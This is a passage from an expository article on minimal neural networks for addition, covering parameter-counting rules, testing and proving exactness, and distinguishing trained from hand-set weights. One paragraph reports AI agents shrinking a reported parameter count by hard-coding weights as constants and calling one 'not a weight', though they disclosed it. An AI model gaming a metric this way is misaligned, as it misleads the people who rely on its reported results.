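The trained model's parameter count depends just as much on the counting rules. Zarechnev's 57 excludes four constants that define the spiral and six position values fixed at zero. The investment firm Paradigm runs a rival contest with stricter rules. According to its *About the Addition Competition*, frozen parameters count, and so do most other numbers stored with the model. Under these rules, MicroAdder would have 67 parameters if it stored the ten excluded values. Both contests count a shared parameter only once. Without sharing, and with ordinary tables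 for digits and positions, a network of MicroAdder's dimensions would have about 166 parameters, or 1.7 times TinyAdder's 95. That comparison is still rough, but it is fairer than comparing 57 with 5.

It is easy to lower a parameter count artificially by treating weights as constants. In the session after the one that produced the five-parameter adder, Ganesan's agents announced a one-parameter model after two and a half minutes. They had moved four of the five weights into the program code as fixed numbers, which the parameter counter did not include. A code comment described one of them as "not a weight". The agents disclosed the change in their final message, and a stricter counter restored the total to five. But the stricter count also depends on convention, since it excludes the position code's period of 11, which the adder needs to work.

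The ratio of parameter counts is a poor measure of how hard it is to find weights by training, because it also depends on how skilfully entrants shared weights and on what each contest counts. The April record holders have architectures of almost the same size. Both have one layer, one attention head and two feedforward neurons. The hand-coded model represents each token by two numbers, and the trained model uses three. The hand-coded model has fewer parameters mainly because its designer tied more of the weights together or set them to zero.

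### Training the smallest designs from random weights

A cleaner comparison would train the smallest hand-coded architecture from random weights. Nobody seems to have published such an attempt for the five- or ten-parameter adder. Ganesan's agents ran their model with random weights, but only to check that the answers depended on the weights. Its accuracy fell to zero, and they did not then train it.

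TinyAdder's designer doubts that training could find the 36-parameter solution, though this is untested. The solution gives the output digits extremely large scores, which would probably make training unstable, and almost nobody trains in double precision.

The closest experiment, Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, replaces attention with a convolution, which applies the same few weights to each position and its neighbours. If three neighbouring pairs of digits have weights in the ratio 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, a handful of ReLU neurons can compute the output digit. Liu estimates that a hand-built version needs about ten parameters and gets 99.5% of sums right. It fails only when three carries follow one another, so it would pass a 99% accuracy threshold despite this known flaw.

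Liu expected training to need a larger network, because weights of such different sizes are hard to learn and ReLU neurons can stop responding if their initial weights are poor. The network that learned the task had 181 parameters, about 18 times as many as the hand-made design. Its first convolution learned weights in a ratio of roughly 1 to 10 to 100, as in that design. Liu does not say how often smaller versions failed, so a network with fewer than 181 parameters might also be able to learn the task.

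The output formula of Ganesan's adder determines how accurate its weights must be. If the other weights are correct, ω can be about 3.4% too large or 4.7% too small without changing any digit, and the gain can be off by almost 3% either way. The carry threshold can lie nearly anywhere between zero and twice its published value. The attention and the carry sigmoid only need to be sharp enough. If a program drew ω between 0 and π, the gain and threshold between 0 and 4, and the two sharpness values between 0 and 100, then by a rough estimate one draw in several thousand would give a working adder.

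A computer could try that many settings quickly, since a few sums are enough to reject most of them. Random search is a generic method, so the board's rules would seem to allow the result as a trained entry with five parameters. The result would not show that gradient descent can find the weights. Gradient descent might do worse than guessing, because ω is inside a cosine and the loss can rise and fall several times as ω approaches the right value.

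## How to test or prove that a network is exact

There are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, so a network with AdderBoard's minimum accuracy of 99% can get 10¹⁸ of them wrong. Even a perfect score on random tests can leave many errors undetected. A network with error rate p passes all m random tests with probability (1 − p)^m. For 10,000 tests, this probability is 5% at an error rate of 0.03%, so passing them all rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. An error rate of 0.03% would still mean 3 × 10¹⁶ wrong pairs. Ruling out rates above one in a billion with the same confidence takes about three billion tests without an error.

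Random tests also contain very few hard sums. Of the 100 possible digit pairs at a decimal position, 45 start a carry and 10 let one pass through. The probability that a carry starts in the last digit and passes through the other nine is 0.45 × 10⁻⁹. A network that fails on all of these sums and no others gets 45 billion pairs wrong, yet a test of 10,000 random sums would expose it only about once in 220,000 tests.

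In 10,000 random ten-digit sums, the expected number of carries that pass through at least k positions is 10,000 × (10 − k) × 0.45 × 10^(−k).

| Positions passed through | Expected number in 10,000 sums |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 4,050 |
| At least 3 | 32 |
| At least 5 | 0.23 |
| At least 7 | 0.0014 |
| 9 | 0.0000045 |

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* tests each model on a million questions. If the questions were random ten-digit sums, about one such test in 2,200 would include the longest possible carry chain.

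A random test is also unlikely to include small sums such as 7 + 5, because only one in a billion of the numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999 has a single digit.

### Choosing better test sums

According to *Mathematical Modeling of General Inaccurate Adders* (2016), Babbage studied carry chains in the 19th century for decimal adding machines. A tester can construct them directly by choosing where a carry starts and how many positions it passes through, which gives 55 combinations for ten-digit numbers. Each combination needs a counterpart in which the starting digits sum to 9 or less, so that no carry starts. With 100 sums for each of the 110 cases and the other positions filled at random, the test has 11,000 sums, slightly more than the usual 10,000.

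Known failures suggest three additions:

- **Repeated digits.** There are only 100 pairs of such numbers for each length. They exposed faults in four of Papazov and colleagues' binary adders that random tests had missed.
- **Boundary values.** These include 0, 1, powers of ten, the largest allowed number, equal numbers and numbers of very different lengths. Early models in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* answered −000000 instead of +000000 when they subtracted a number from itself.
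- **Every length, including lengths beyond the training data.** The tester should choose the length first and then the digits. Skipping lengths is risky, because a wrong rule can fail at one particular length, like the binary adder that stops at the fourth digit.

Before drawing conclusions from a network's failures, the tester has to compare them with ordinary sums. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), almost all failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them in a row. More than 98% of random 20-digit sums have both features, so the failures would look much the same even if carries had nothing to do with them.

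### How one extra neuron defeats a test set

A test set like this covers only the faults that its designer thought of. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies how many labelled examples would be enough, in principle, to prove that a network is correct. A certificate is a set of examples that rules out every wrong function in a given class, such as all the functions that networks of a certain size can compute. If the class contains only addition and addition without carries, a single sum with a carry is a certificate for addition. A larger class may need a larger certificate.

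Their main theorem concerns circuits with at least two layers of threshold neurons. If such a circuit can compute a function with s neurons, then every certificate for that function in the class of circuits with s + 1 neurons and the same depth has at least 2^t examples, where t can be any number up to the number of input bits.

The proof uses the extra neuron to spoil a correct circuit:

1. Choose t of the input bits. They can form 2^t patterns, and each pattern defines a block of inputs.
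2. For one pattern, set the extra neuron to fire only on that block. For the pattern 101, the neuron is step(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1.5), which is 1 only if the three bits are 1, 0 and 1.
3. Connect this neuron to the output with a weight large enough to override everything else. The circuit then gives one fixed answer throughout the block. Choose the answer that is wrong for at least half of the block.
4. Repeat this for each pattern. The result is 2^t faulty circuits, no two of which err on the same input.

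One example can rule out at most one of these circuits, so a certificate needs at least 2^t examples. If t equals the number of input bits, each block contains a single input, and the only certificate is the complete list of inputs.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar result for transformers. One extra attention head in the last layer and six more numbers per token are enough to make certificates exponentially large. They also show that some functions have small certificates before the transformer is enlarged, but they do not show that addition is one of them.

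Tolerating a few mistakes hardly reduces the number of examples needed. One output digit of a 32-bit adder depends on 64 input bits. By their bound, guaranteeing at most a million mistakes on that digit would still take at least 2⁴³ examples, or about 8.8 trillion. Guaranteeing an error rate below some fixed percentage takes far fewer examples, but can still permit 10¹⁸ wrong sums.

Addition can illustrate the construction. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis build a circuit with two threshold neurons that accepts a proposed sum only if it is correct. Adding a third neuron can make the circuit accept any answer when the first number has one particular value. For 32-bit numbers, the faulty circuit errs on about one input in 4.3 billion, and each of the 2³² possible values gives a different faulty circuit.

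The theorem covers every function the architecture can compute, but a tester only has to check networks produced by training. Someone could insert such a neuron deliberately, but there is no obvious reason why gradient descent would produce one.

### Trained networks that passed strict checks

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore also trained transformers to accept or reject proposed binary sums. Each had four layers and about 205,000 parameters. During training, the networks also had to predict the correct digits, carries and column totals, which gave them much more guidance than a yes-or-no label alone. For each pair of numbers, the training examples were the correct sum and every version of it with one bit flipped.

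Back de Luca and Fountoulakis counted a network as finished only when it made no mistakes on two fixed sets of up to 20,000 pairs each, one from the training data and one from separate data. They collected 150 finished networks for each of three lengths, then tested each network on every example from the quarter of possible pairs they had kept out of training.

| Length of the numbers | Held-out examples | Faulty networks, out of 150 | Median errors per faulty network | Most errors |
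|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 | 29 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 | 292 |

The final test also became 358 times as large, so the increase from 1 to 44 is not good evidence that longer numbers are harder to learn exactly. A typical faulty 12-bit network errs on about one example in 3.8 million, so it would most likely have passed a test as small as the 8-bit one. The earlier checks were also small enough for faulty networks to pass. A 10-bit network with five errors would pass a fresh check of 20,000 pairs, or 240,000 examples, about two times in three.

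No two of the ten faulty 10-bit networks shared an error. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 faulty networks shared none with one another. Ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten 10-bit networks, but only someone who already knew the errors could choose them. Random sampling would need 3,010,601 examples for a 95% chance of exposing all ten.

This number is large mostly because one network makes only a single error, which a sample finds only if it includes that one example. For a network with five errors, the sample would need to be 45% of the test set, or about 1.4 million examples. Because the networks' errors do not overlap, a majority vote of any three of the ten would be right on every held-out example.

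The errors clustered to some extent. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tried a smaller test with only the correct sum and the flips of its three highest bits. At 10 bits, this test had a third of the examples but 90% of the places where any network erred. Random sampling from it was still inefficient, because some networks had only one error in it. One faulty 12-bit network had none. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis say that other subsets might work better. A test organised by carry length would be an obvious candidate.

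### Testing every input

At 10 bits, random sampling needs almost 96% of the held-out examples to reach 95% confidence, so a tester might as well run them all. *Spec2Weights* checks all 327,680 possible inputs to a hand-set network that performs five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers. This took 4.5 seconds. At the same speed, the same check on 16-bit numbers would take about three and a half days.

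Knowing how the network works can shorten the list of inputs to test. Another network in *Spec2Weights* verifies the checksum of 16-digit card numbers, of which there are 10¹⁶. Each digit adds a fixed amount to the totals in the hidden neurons, so if two different beginnings of a card number give the same totals, the same remaining digits will give the same result for both. The check therefore groups such beginnings together. It needs at most 145 groups and takes a tenth of a second.

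This method needs access to the weights. The certificate theorem applies only when a tester sees inputs and outputs but not the weights, so a proof based on the weights can avoid its bound.

### Proofs from the weights

Anselmi's proof for the hand-adjusted two-neuron adder shows how this works for a network that reads numbers of any length. The adder's whole memory is a single number Z. If S is the sum of the two incoming digits, the neurons compute

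- h₁ = tanh(S/4 + Z − 0.7)
- h₂ = tanh(−9S/4 − 35Z/4 + 3.5)

The new memory is −0.4h₁ − 0.25h₂, and the output digit is 1 if Y = 4h₁ + h₂ + 1 is positive. Carry 0 corresponds to values of Z from −0.058 to 0.015, and carry 1 to values from 0.21 to 0.283. The proof involves calculating where each interval can end up for each value of S.

| Old carry | S | Range of the new memory | New carry | Y | Output digit |
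|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.0115 to 0.0061 | 0 | At most −0.381 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.0487 to −0.0380 | 0 | At least 0.069 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.2150 to 0.2760 | 1 | At most −0.466 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.0510 to −0.0351 | 0 | At least 0.114 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2262 to 0.2766 | 1 | At most −0.470 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2164 to 0.2443 | 1 | At least 0.047 | 1 |

All six rows agree with binary addition, and every range lies strictly inside the correct interval, so the adder is exact at every length for the same reason as the three-neuron version. The range calculation must cover points inside each interval as well as its ends, because the new memory combines one rising and one falling function of Z and can reach its highest or lowest value between the ends. Anselmi includes those points.

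The proof is short because the network has only two neurons and its memory is a single number. For larger networks, one can use an SMT solver, a program that either finds an input that violates a given condition or proves that none exists. *Spec2Weights* used one to prove in 63 seconds that a hand-set network correctly recognises check in chess. Proofs for these networks take little computation because the weights are mostly small whole numbers or short binary fractions, which is rarely true of trained weights.

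In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation such proofs take for trained weights. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The table gives averages over these networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
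| Analyse the main parts of the network separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the learned structure inside the parts | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, but the accuracy it guarantees is more than four percentage points lower. A proof must cover the worst case for anything it does not explain. Small irregularities in the weights rarely all push in the same direction, but the proof has to allow for that possibility, and these allowances add up across the network. The method is therefore useful for guaranteeing high accuracy, but a guarantee of 95% does not show that a network is exact.

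Proofs become much easier if the architecture forces trained networks to be discrete. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained an attention layer that passes on only yes-or-no comparisons. The task was to work out from statements about parents whether one person is another's ancestor. Because each trained layer amounts to a finite table, two finite checks on its weights determine whether it is correct for any number of statements. All 23 layers that had learned the task passed. Their correctness still depends on the statements containing no cycles and on the language model that supplies them reading them correctly. Papazov and colleagues reach a similar result for arithmetic by extracting discrete machines after training.

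### Programs that only deal with two columns at a time

A finite test can also cover numbers of any length if only a finite number of situations can arise for the network. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) was the first paper to prove in this way that a learned program generalises perfectly. It used the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, in which an LSTM controls a set of small programs. For addition, the LSTM receives one column at a time: a digit from each number, the carry and the output. It then selects the next program to call, such as one that adds the column or one that moves left.

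In the original version, the main program loops over the columns and the LSTM keeps its memory from the first column to the last, so its behaviour in column 5,000 could depend on everything before it. Cai and colleagues changed the training traces so that the main program adds one column, moves left and then calls itself. Each call resets the memory to zero and takes a fixed number of steps, which involve only two neighbouring columns.

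Cai and colleagues trained both versions on 200 traces of sums with up to three digits. Both made no mistakes on any length they tried, up to 5,000 digits, so testing could not tell them apart. But only the recursive version can be verified. Two columns contain four digits, with or without an incoming carry, which makes 20,000 combinations and presumably accounts for most of the verification set of 20,181 sums. The trained network took the correct action at every step of every sum in this set. Together with the reset, this proves that it adds numbers of any length, provided that the two numbers have equal length and no leading zeros. (Cai and colleagues say a slightly larger set would remove the second condition, and that the first is not essential either.)

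The check takes little computation, but preparing for it takes work. The training traces have to show the network how to divide the problem, and someone has to prove that the verification set is complete, because a single missing case would invalidate the conclusion. Small design choices can change how many cases the set needs. For bubble sort, a simple sorting method, Cai and colleagues first let the controller see the values it was sorting, which led to an unmanageable number of cases. When they showed it only which of two values was larger, a single list of ten items was enough.

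Mohsenvand's calculator, which reads one of 2,446 views at each step, follows the same principle. Addition needs only 242 of these views, because each step reads a single column with two digits or blanks and a carry. Checking all 2,446 took three and a half minutes on a laptop. The underlying language model passed only 12 of them before training, so the calculator's exactness was learned, and the full check guarantees it for every length.

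Mohsenvand also proves that the restriction to a small view is necessary. Suppose each step could also read all earlier steps, as when a language model writes out its reasoning. An attention head could then shift the output towards a wrong answer by a small amount that grows with the number of steps. For any finite set of tests, some setting of this head leaves every tested answer correct but causes an error on a longer run.

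### Rounding, and mistakes in hand-set weights

Most of these proofs are about exact arithmetic, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that the result can depend on the order of operations. In 64-bit floating point, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a way to search for inputs on which a network violates a property that a verifier has supposedly proved. Testing the network on every input avoids the problem only if the network later runs on the same kind of hardware with the same settings.

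One remedy is to measure how much rounding a network can tolerate. In Mohsenvand's calculator, every correct output scores at least 3.02 higher than any alternative, so no answer changes as long as each score shifts by less than 1.51. Processing several views at once shifted scores by up to 1.09, which is within that limit. Storing the weights of an earlier version with only 4 bits each moved some correct outputs from 9.4 above an alternative to 8.9 below it. In Anselmi's adder, the smallest margin for the memory is 0.005. Rounding errors in the 32-bit format are tens of thousands of times smaller than that, but in bfloat16 they are of the same order as the margin, so the proof would have to be redone.

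*Spec2Weights* gives a rule for weights that are whole numbers or short binary fractions. The rule expresses every term of a neuron's weighted sum, including the bias, as a multiple of the smallest step that occurs in the sum. If the absolute values of these multiples never add up to more than 2²⁴, the sum is exact in the 32-bit format, whatever the order of addition. The rule does not hold if the software switches to a less precise format to save time, as it often does on graphics processors.

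Hand-set weights need this check as much as trained ones do, and they can also contain simple mistakes. One network in *Spec2Weights* calculates the day of the week. The language model that wrote its weights set one constant to 4 instead of 5, so every answer was wrong by one day.

Rounding errors are harder to notice. The one-layer adder's limit of 23 bits in the 32-bit format depends on all thresholds being whole numbers. If a designer lowers each threshold by 0.5 to leave a margin on both sides, the highest becomes 12,582,911.5, which the 32-bit format rounds up to 12,582,912. For 8,388,607 + 4,194,305, the weighted sum is exactly 12,582,912, so the neuron doesn't fire and the network outputs 8,388,608 instead of 12,582,912. Applying the rule would have revealed the problem, since the terms, counted in steps of 0.5, can add up to 58.7 million, far more than 2²⁴. Lowering each threshold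 by 1 instead keeps them all whole numbers, and the adder is then exact at 23 bits.

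## How to tell learned weights from designed ones

A proof that a network adds correctly works the same way whether its weights were trained or set by hand, so it doesn't show where they came from. The weights and the algorithm they carry out can have different sources, so the origin of each is a separate question.

Sometimes neither comes from training. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to write the weights of a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. Claude had the rules and program code of the task, but no data and no chance to test the result. In its network, only six of 4,610 numbers differ from zero. They push the cart left or right according to the sign of

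1.0 × position + 1.7 × speed + 19 × angle + 3.5 × rate of turning.

The network got a perfect score in 100 test runs. The formula is a standard kind of controller from engineering textbooks, so Claude supplied only the numbers.

Researchers trained each transformer in *InterpBench* (2024) to implement a circuit they had chosen in advance. Such a network did learn its weights, but saying that it "learned" its task misleadingly suggests that it also found the algorithm through training.

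### Checks on where the algorithm came from

The easiest check is to list everything that people fixed before training. For MicroAdder, the 57-parameter trained adder, the list includes the digit codes arranged in an arc, the shared weights, the fixed position values and the early training examples with many carries. Each item supplies some knowledge of addition, and the parameter count includes none of that knowledge.

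In very small designs, we can measure in bits how much was left to training. Choosing one of the nine intended settings of a two-input neural addition unit takes about 3.2 bits, and choosing one of the two settings of Curry's gate takes one.

Making a network's hand-set parts trainable one at a time and retraining it can show which parts mattered, which a list of them cannot. Curry's unit converged far less often without its fixed weights, so those weights were an essential part of the solution. Making MicroAdder's spiral of position codes trainable would probably change little, because an earlier version learned nearly the same values.

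Another check, which AdderBoard's rules do not require, is to train the same design on a different task. A good test for MicroAdder would be to randomly reassign the meanings of the ten digit symbols. For a network with a separate code for each symbol, this would be the same task with the symbols renamed. MicroAdder would probably have trouble learning it, because its arc puts the symbols in numerical order from the start.

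Finally, one can retrain the network from several random seeds. If the runs learn different algorithms, the design and the data did not determine which one the network would learn. If they all learn the same one, the cause could be the task, a built-in constraint or the training method, and one needs the other checks to tell these apart.

### A learned adder with an old design

Primozic's *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a small network trained to add two 8-bit numbers, dropping any carry beyond the eighth bit. The network receives each bit as −1 or 1 and has three layers of 12, 10 and 8 neurons, with 422 parameters. Primozic expected training to produce the textbook circuit, in which five logic gates handle each bit and pass a carry to the next. He thought this might take eight layers.

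The trained network works differently. One neuron in its first layer has a bias of −0.061 and these weights, starting from the lowest bit:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bits 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.061 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Second number | 0.062 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The doubling weights turn a row of bits into a single quantity, as a digital-to-analogue converter does. If the smallest weights are 0.0625 and the bias is −0.0625, the four lowest bits of each number and the bias give a positive total exactly when those bits produce a carry. The total is 0.0625 for 15 + 1 and −0.0625 for 15 + 0. The fifth bits then add −2, 0 or 2. The fifth digit of the answer is 1 if the result is between −4 and −2 or between 0 and 2, and 0 otherwise.

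A wave-shaped activation function can extract a digit that alternates like this. For the first layer, Primozic had designed a function that resembles one period of a flattened sine wave. The later layers combine these waves and flatten them further towards −1 and 1.

This neuron obtains the carry in one step, while the gate circuit passes it from bit to bit. But it computes the same weighted sum as the hand-set adder with one hidden layer, and applies a wave to it where that adder uses three thresholds. Primozic neither supplied nor expected the algorithm that training found, though Cannas had published the same idea in 1995. A researcher's surprise at a solution is therefore poor evidence that no designer would have chosen it.

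The activation function may have supplied part of the algorithm. When Primozic replaced it with a sine, training reached much the same solution, with weights that were fractions of π. But a sine is also a wave, so a first layer of ReLU neurons would better test whether the solution depends on the activation function.

The round weights are also partly learned and partly set by hand. Primozic noticed many values close to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and then repeatedly set them to the nearest round number during training. The doubling also appears in unrounded weights, such as 0.194, 0.390 and 0.726, so the rounding did not cause it.

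Primozic reports perfect accuracy on "all 32,385 possible input combinations". There are 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers, or 32,896 if the order does not matter, so the check missed at least 511.

### Modular addition

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number p, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 is 2. It is the best-studied case because researchers have both a formula for the weights and detailed accounts of how training reaches them.

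Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used a network with one hidden layer and no biases. Each input number is a list of p entries with a single 1, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 lies between 4 and 6. The hidden neurons square their totals. Each neuron has a frequency k and two random angles, φ₁ and φ₂, and its weights are

- cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) for the first number n
- cos(2πkm/p + φ₂) for the second number m
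- cos(2πkq/p + φ₁ + φ₂) for each possible answer q.

Squaring the sum of two cosines produces their product, which contains a cosine of the sum of their angles. Multiplying that by the output weight gives, among other terms,

½ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p).

This term is ½ in every neuron for the right answer, but for a wrong answer it varies with the frequency and cancels when summed over all neurons. The other terms depend on the random angles and nearly average out if there are enough neurons, so the formula is approximate and becomes more accurate as the network gets wider.

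Gromov also trained this network from random weights, for p = 97, on about half of the 9,409 possible pairs. It first memorised the training pairs and only much later got the others right. By then its weights were close to cosines, and the angle in the output weights was close to the sum of the other two. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the formula did, because training adjusts the angles instead of leaving them random. Their weights contained some noise that the formula lacks.

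The network does well on the checks. Its input format and layers are generic, and it learned the cosines with both plain gradient descent and a more elaborate optimiser, with or without penalties on the weights. The same design also learned n² + m² and multiplication, although it never got above 1% accuracy on n³ + nm² + m. Gromov had no formula for the multiplication weights when the network learned them, so the solution cannot have come from one. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later supplied a formula and found that trained networks reach similar weights.

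*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that showing cosine weights solve the task does not explain why training finds them. It traces the choice of frequencies to statistics of the training data that dominate the early gradients. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, track individual neurons during training. Each neuron's random initial weights mix all possible frequencies. The frequencies that start out strong, with input and output angles already well matched, grow fastest, and one of them eventually dominates. The random start therefore determines which frequency each neuron gets, but the cosine form appeared in every run.

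He et al. trained with ReLU neurons and then replaced the activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x² but fell to about 4%, chance level for p = 23, with x or x³. The learned algorithm works without ReLU, but only if the activation function treats positive and negative totals partly alike.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers can also misjudge how many algorithms training has found. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported two algorithms for modular addition, both of which place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs, while the "pizza" algorithm adds the two points as vectors. The vector sum points halfway between the two points and shrinks as they move apart, so the signal's strength depends on the difference between the inputs. Networks seemed to switch abruptly between the two algorithms as their width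 or the strength of their attention changed.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025; ICLR 2026), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues found that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. They trained hundreds of networks with p = 59 and examined the neurons in groups that shared a frequency, instead of one at a time. They also downloaded a clock network and a pizza network from the earlier study. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each group, and the inputs formed the disc that vector addition predicts, so the supposed clock was also a pizza. A pure clock remains possible in theory, but their evidence suggests that training does not produce it.

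One other architecture, which receives the two inputs side by side instead of adding them, formed a torus in four dimensions. The disc is a flattened version of the torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat all these networks as one family, though whether they count as one depends on how abstractly one describes an algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and describes clocks and pizzas as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from several remainders. This makes the results of retraining look more uniform than they did in 2023, at least in this one task.

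### What changes from seed to seed

Weights that look unrelated can carry out the same computation. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three small transformers from different seeds to predict a random sequence with four states. Their weights had almost no similarity. Yet in each network, the task depended on only three of the 64 dimensions of the internal state. Removing those three reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 61 left it unchanged.

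Some of the difference between networks trained from different seeds is trivial, because the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. The 12 neurons in the first layer of Primozic's adder can be arranged in 479 million orders without changing the network's outputs. A fair comparison must first match up the neurons or, like Schiffman's, avoid comparing individual weights.

Schiffman also trained three transformers on addition modulo 53. All of them learned to add by rotation, but with different sets of frequencies. When training continued with weight decay, the part of the network involved in the task grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, but it stayed compact without weight decay. Weight decay penalizes the squares of the weights, so spreading a signal across more frequencies reduces the penalty. A signal of strength 1 in one frequency has a penalty of 1² = 1, whereas two signals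 of strength ½ have a total penalty of ¼ + ¼ = ½.

He et al. found that weight decay removes stray frequencies from each neuron. This doesn't contradict the previous result, because each neuron can use fewer frequencies while the network as a whole uses more.

Networks trained from different seeds can also learn different algorithms. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. The networks trained on the same data in the same order and reached perfect accuracy at this length. Removing the second attention layer made no difference in some networks but reduced accuracy to about zero in the others. Only the networks that used both layers could sort much longer lists. The others failed on lists of consecutive numbers, which are very rare among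 random lists of 16 but become more typical as a list fills up the available range.

With equal starting scales for both layers, 26% of 100 seeds learned the version that generalises. Raising the second layer's scale from 0.01 to 0.013 increased this to 100%, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to zero. Anyone who saw only the adjusted runs might conclude that sorting requires one particular algorithm, although the starting scale, chosen before training, determined which one the network learned. Using more of the network does not always help, because when the task was to find the smallest number, the networks that did not need the second attention layer generalised better.

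### Signs in the weights themselves

If you have only one finished network and no record of how it was made, the weights are the only evidence. Zeros and round values suggest design. Most weights in the transformers that *Tracr* compiles are zero, and *InterpBench* reports that these weights look very different from trained weights. But training can produce the same kinds of values if a penalty or repeated rounding pushes the weights toward them, as in the neural addition unit and Primozic's adder.

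Designed weights can also look messy. Gromov's formula yields hardly any round values, and because its angles are random, the weights look like noise until someone plots them in order. A designer can also add noise. The carry neuron step(a + b + c − 1.5) has a margin of 0.5, so it still gives the right carry for bits of 0 and 1 if each weight and the bias change by less than 0.125. For example, weights of 1.07, 0.94 and 1.11 with a bias of −1.42 look trained, but the neuron still computes every carry correctly.

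Redundancy suggests that the weights were learned, since a designer rarely has a reason to compute the same thing in 26 ways. Gromov's formula is an exception because it repeats each frequency with different angles to cancel errors. MicroAdder was trained, but it has little redundancy left after Zarechnev's pruning.

Traces of the random starting weights are probably stronger evidence. An input that is always zero produces no gradient for its weights, so without weight decay they keep their starting values. In one of Kundu's tests, Claude used this to work out that only six of a network's ten inputs were in use, and then identified the task from that. Claude also recognised all ten untrained networks in the study, partly because common software draws the starting weights from a range that depends on the number of inputs. However, weight decay or pruning can erase these traces, and a designer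 can fake them, because random weights on an unused input don't affect the output.

Kundu did not test whether Claude could distinguish trained weights from hand-set ones. Claude was much worse at recognising training data than structure. It answered "English" in all 15 runs with three text models, although one had been trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters.

Neither a network's answers nor its weights can show whether the weights were learned or designed, because anyone can copy a trained network by hand, number by number. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presents ways to forge training logs with little computation, and concludes that nobody can build a provably secure check without understanding optimisation better. Running the training again is more useful. If published code produces working adders from new random seeds, then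 training can find such weights, even if a particular copy was set by hand.

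## Where the correct weights cannot be written down in advance

Setting a network's weights by hand works only if somebody already knows what they should be. A program that adds up the prices on a photographed receipt needs an adder, whose weights anyone can write down, but it also needs a reader that turns pixels into digits, and nobody knows a formula for that. Working out from a sentence whether to add or subtract is a similar problem. Such tasks are the best argument for training. If the network contains an exact adder, gradient descent can train the other parts from the final answer alone, without a label for every digit.

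### How an error passes through an exact unit

Suppose a trainable reader turns each of two images into a number, and a neuron with the fixed weights [1, 1] adds the results. For images of a 7 and a 3, the reader outputs 6.5 and 3.1. The sum is 9.6 instead of 10, so the slope of the squared error with respect to the sum is −0.8. Because both weights are 1, the slope with respect to each reading is also −0.8. Gradient descent therefore raises both readings, although 3.1 was already too high.

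Other examples correct this mistake. If one reader handles both images, it must read a 3 as 3 for two 3s to add up to 6. Two separate readers could get every sum right and still misread the digits, with one reading every digit too high by one and the other too low by one.

An exact multiplier scales the gradient for each factor by the other factor, so the image network gets no correction for one digit when its output for the other is 0. The products also don't determine the sign, because a network that outputs −3 for a 3 and −7 for a 7 still gives 21. But fixing the multiplier's weights rules out some wrong solutions. In Madsen and Johansen's experiment, the image network could output 81 for a 9 only because the multiplier's weight could settle at 0.1.

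A digit adder made of step functions passes back no slope at all. One way around this is for the reader to output probabilities. If p(a) is the probability that the first image shows the digit a, and q(b) the probability that the second shows b, then

P(sum = s) = Σ_a p(a) · q(s − a).

This formula contains the whole addition table, so the network only has to learn to read the digits. The formula is still smooth. For example, if the correct sum is 10 and q(3) is 0.9, raising p(7) by 0.01 raises the probability of the correct sum by 0.009.

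### Networks that learned to read numbers

The experiments by Trask and colleagues were harder because training had to find the weights of the arithmetic unit as well as those of the reader. When given a single image instead of a row of ten, their digit-summing network with a NAC gave the right digit 97.6% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the version with a NALU and 0% for an LSTM. So the network with the NAC had learned to read digits fairly well from the sums alone.

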